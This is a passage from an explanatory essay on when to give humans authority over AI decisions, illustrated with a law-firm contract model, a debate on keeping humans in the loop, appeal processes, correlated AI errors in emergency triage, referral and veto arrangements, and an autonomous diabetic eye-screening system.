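| Chance that the lawyer learns what she needs (e) | 65% | 30% |
| Contracts settled by the lawyer's knowledge | 650 | 90 |
| Contracts settled by the AI's knowledge | 245 | 700 |
| Contracts on which neither knows enough | 105 | 210 |
| Value to the firm | £862,500 | £785,500 |

The AI is more reliable than the lawyer even when she is trying hard (70% against 65%), yet the firm gains £77,000 by putting her in charge. She works harder when she is in charge, which halves the number of contracts on which neither she nor the AI has enough information. The advantage disappears once the AI succeeds about 94% of the time, because she can then add little.

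The advantage of letting the lawyer decide also disappears if authority doesn't make her work harder. If her caseload held her to 30% in both arrangements, the firm would get £775,000 when she decided and £785,500 when the AI did. The result would be the same for a lawyer who was just as happy with the AI's choice as with her own (β = 1). She would gain nothing from being in charge, so in the model there is little reason to give authority to an expert who wants exactly what the organisation wants.

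One experiment supports the claim that people try less hard when the AI is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The study doesn't show that having the final say restores people's effort, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command even though they could refuse any command.

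The model also assumes that an informed expert never makes a mistake and that the AI stays silent when it doesn't know. Real experts overrule good advice, and AI systems give confident wrong answers. Mistaken overruling makes human authority less valuable than the model implies, while confident errors make it more valuable if the expert can spot them.

Athey and colleagues also conclude that an organisation might do best with a less reliable AI than it could have, or with one biased towards options the expert dislikes, because either would push her to investigate. A hospital could hardly defend giving patients worse advice to keep its doctors alert, but it could get some of the same effort by hiding the AI's answer in a sample of cases.

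### Nielsen's case against the human in the loop

Nielsen argues that organisations should keep humans in the loop far less, or not at all. He separates agency (deciding what to do) from judgement (choosing methods and assessing quality along the way). In his view, human agency remains essential but human judgement is rapidly losing its value. As AI improves, he expects most competent professionals to enter a "trough of mediocrity", where their interference makes the AI's work worse. Only exceptional people would still improve it.

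He adds that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, so they may accept the AI's routine answers and overrule it when a correct answer matters most. He also objects to the amount of expert time that pairing takes. If an AI is 95% accurate on its own, and an expert and the AI together reach 96% after half an hour of the expert's work, he would expect an organisation to use the AI alone.

Whether that choice is right depends on how serious a mistake would be. By his figures, experts spend 50 hours reviewing 100 decisions to get one more correct answer. That would be absurd for product descriptions, but worthwhile for contracts that could each bankrupt a company. His objection to reviewing everything is fair, but it is weak when experts review only the few decisions where a mistake would be ruinous.

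His argument is strongest when the expert and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, because the organisation is then paying for an expert whose involvement makes decisions worse. Much of his medical evidence comes from Goh's trial, in which clinicians had already selected the relevant facts. But he also cites the related trial on managing patients' care, where doctors with a chatbot only matched the chatbot alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors using the chatbot also took longer than those without it. The trial is a problem for Parsons and Rodman, who treat management as the part of medicine that needs a doctor.

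They could reply that graders can score only the parts of a treatment plan that experts agree on, which don't include choosing between risks on a patient's behalf. Nielsen could accept this, because deciding what a patient is trying to achieve is closer to what he calls agency. The remaining disagreement is about how to pursue that goal, such as which drug to choose once the patient has said which side effects they most want to avoid. The AI's record should count for more than the doctor's title in those decisions.

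### A person to appeal to

People who are refused a loan or a treatment need someone who can listen to them and change the result. The bank employees in Lee's interviews could listen but could hardly ever change the result. People can appeal after the AI has decided, so this argument doesn't require a human to approve every decision beforehand. It may even favour keeping the expert out of the original decision, since someone who has approved a refusal has a reason to defend it.

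Many wrong decisions go uncorrected because the people affected never appeal. If 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and a fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal, even perfect reviewers will correct only 20. The organisation should also review a random sample of refusals that nobody has challenged. Winning an appeal can't undo some harm, such as an unnecessary operation, so a human needs to check decisions that could cause such harm before anyone acts on them.

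### The same mistake in many places

Doctors differ in the mistakes they make, but a flaw in one AI model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a study that used real emergency records. The researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models which patient to see first. They then changed a single detail in the record. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising label moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

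A nurse with a veto is unlikely to catch such an error. One who shares the prejudice will agree with the model, and one who doesn't may see only a few of these patients, each with a plausible reason to wait. The researchers found the pattern by rerunning the same cases with one detail changed, which any hospital could do with its own system.

Experts who work with the same AI may also start to make similar judgments. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic doctors assessed the same cases with and without an AI system. With the AI, the average scores of the three experience groups ranged from 72.7% to 76.0%, and the most junior doctors scored higher than unassisted experts. This is a benefit, especially for hospitals with few senior staff. But similar scores could also mean that the doctors make similar mistakes, in which case giving many of them a veto would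 offer less protection than their number suggests.

The danger of repeated errors is therefore mainly a reason to audit the model centrally and to give someone the power to switch it off everywhere. It can also justify sending some cases to a different model, or to experts working without AI, so that the organisation can compare the results.

### Arrangements between a veto and full automation

An organisation can use the lawyer's knowledge without giving her a veto on all 1,000 contracts. The AI could decide routine cases and refer the rest to her. Or she could review every contract, and a second lawyer could decide whenever she disagrees with the AI. The table continues the example from the start of the section.

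| Arrangement | Clients who get the right advice | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 960 | None |
| Lawyer can overrule the AI on any contract | 942 | 1,000 reviews |
| AI decides 850 and refers 150 | 973 | 150 decisions |
| Second lawyer settles disagreements | about 974 | 1,000 reviews and 78 decisions |

For the referral arrangement, which researchers call deferral, the example assumes that the 150 contracts the AI is least sure about contain 28 of its 40 mistakes, and that the lawyer gets 135 of the 150 right. The AI would have got 122 right, so referral is worthwhile only if she gets more than 81% of these contracts right. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule for combining two opinions can't generally beat both parties if it uses only how accurate each is overall. A referral rule therefore has to use something about the particular case, such as a missing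 document or an unusual clause.

Under referral, no human sees the 850 contracts the AI was confident about, and these contain 12 mistakes. Checking 50 of them at random would miss all 12 mistakes about half the time, so the organisation needs to check a large sample at first.

The second lawyer reviews the 78 contracts on which the first lawyer and the AI disagree, without knowing which opinion is whose. The example assumes that she gets 80% of them right. The AI was right on 48 of the 78, so she must get more than 62% right to improve on the AI's answers. Under this arrangement, the first lawyer's objection only prompts another review, which prevents most of the damage from the first lawyer's 48 mistaken objections. It costs much more than referral for almost the same result, but it can catch mistakes the AI was confident about.

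The human can also hold a veto in one direction only. Medicare's WISeR pilot lets software approve a treatment but requires a clinician to confirm a refusal. The law firm could let its lawyer turn "sign" into "don't sign" but not the reverse. Such a rule reduces one kind of error but allows more of the other, so it makes sense when the first kind is much worse.

Another option is to split the question, so that the AI estimates how likely a large claim is and whether the insurance would cover it, and the owners decide whether the contract is worth that risk. The two parts are rarely fully separate, because an AI that reports only the financial risks leaves out, for example, how a dispute with the utility would affect the company's reputation. The lawyer should therefore settle with the owners which consequences matter to them before she asks for any estimates.

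### An AI that screens for eye disease on its own

Some doctors' practices in the United States already let an AI decide whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so these patients need regular eye examinations. LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration first authorised in 2018 as IDx-DR, analyses photographs of the retina without needing a doctor to interpret them. It then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

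In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 patients in ten primary care practices. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 and send about 84 to a specialist unnecessarily.

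Safeguards limit the harm from those errors. The system is only for adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with this eye disease, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. A missed case is more serious because no human looks at it, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should be tested again within a year. The developer has also said that it accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance, so the clinic's doctor isn't held responsible for the system's diagnosis.

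Giving a specialist a veto over every result would defeat the system's purpose, which is to reach patients who might otherwise have no eye examination. The system is also used for only one narrow question, on which patients' values hardly differ. The patient and the specialist still make the harder choice of what to do about a damaged retina.
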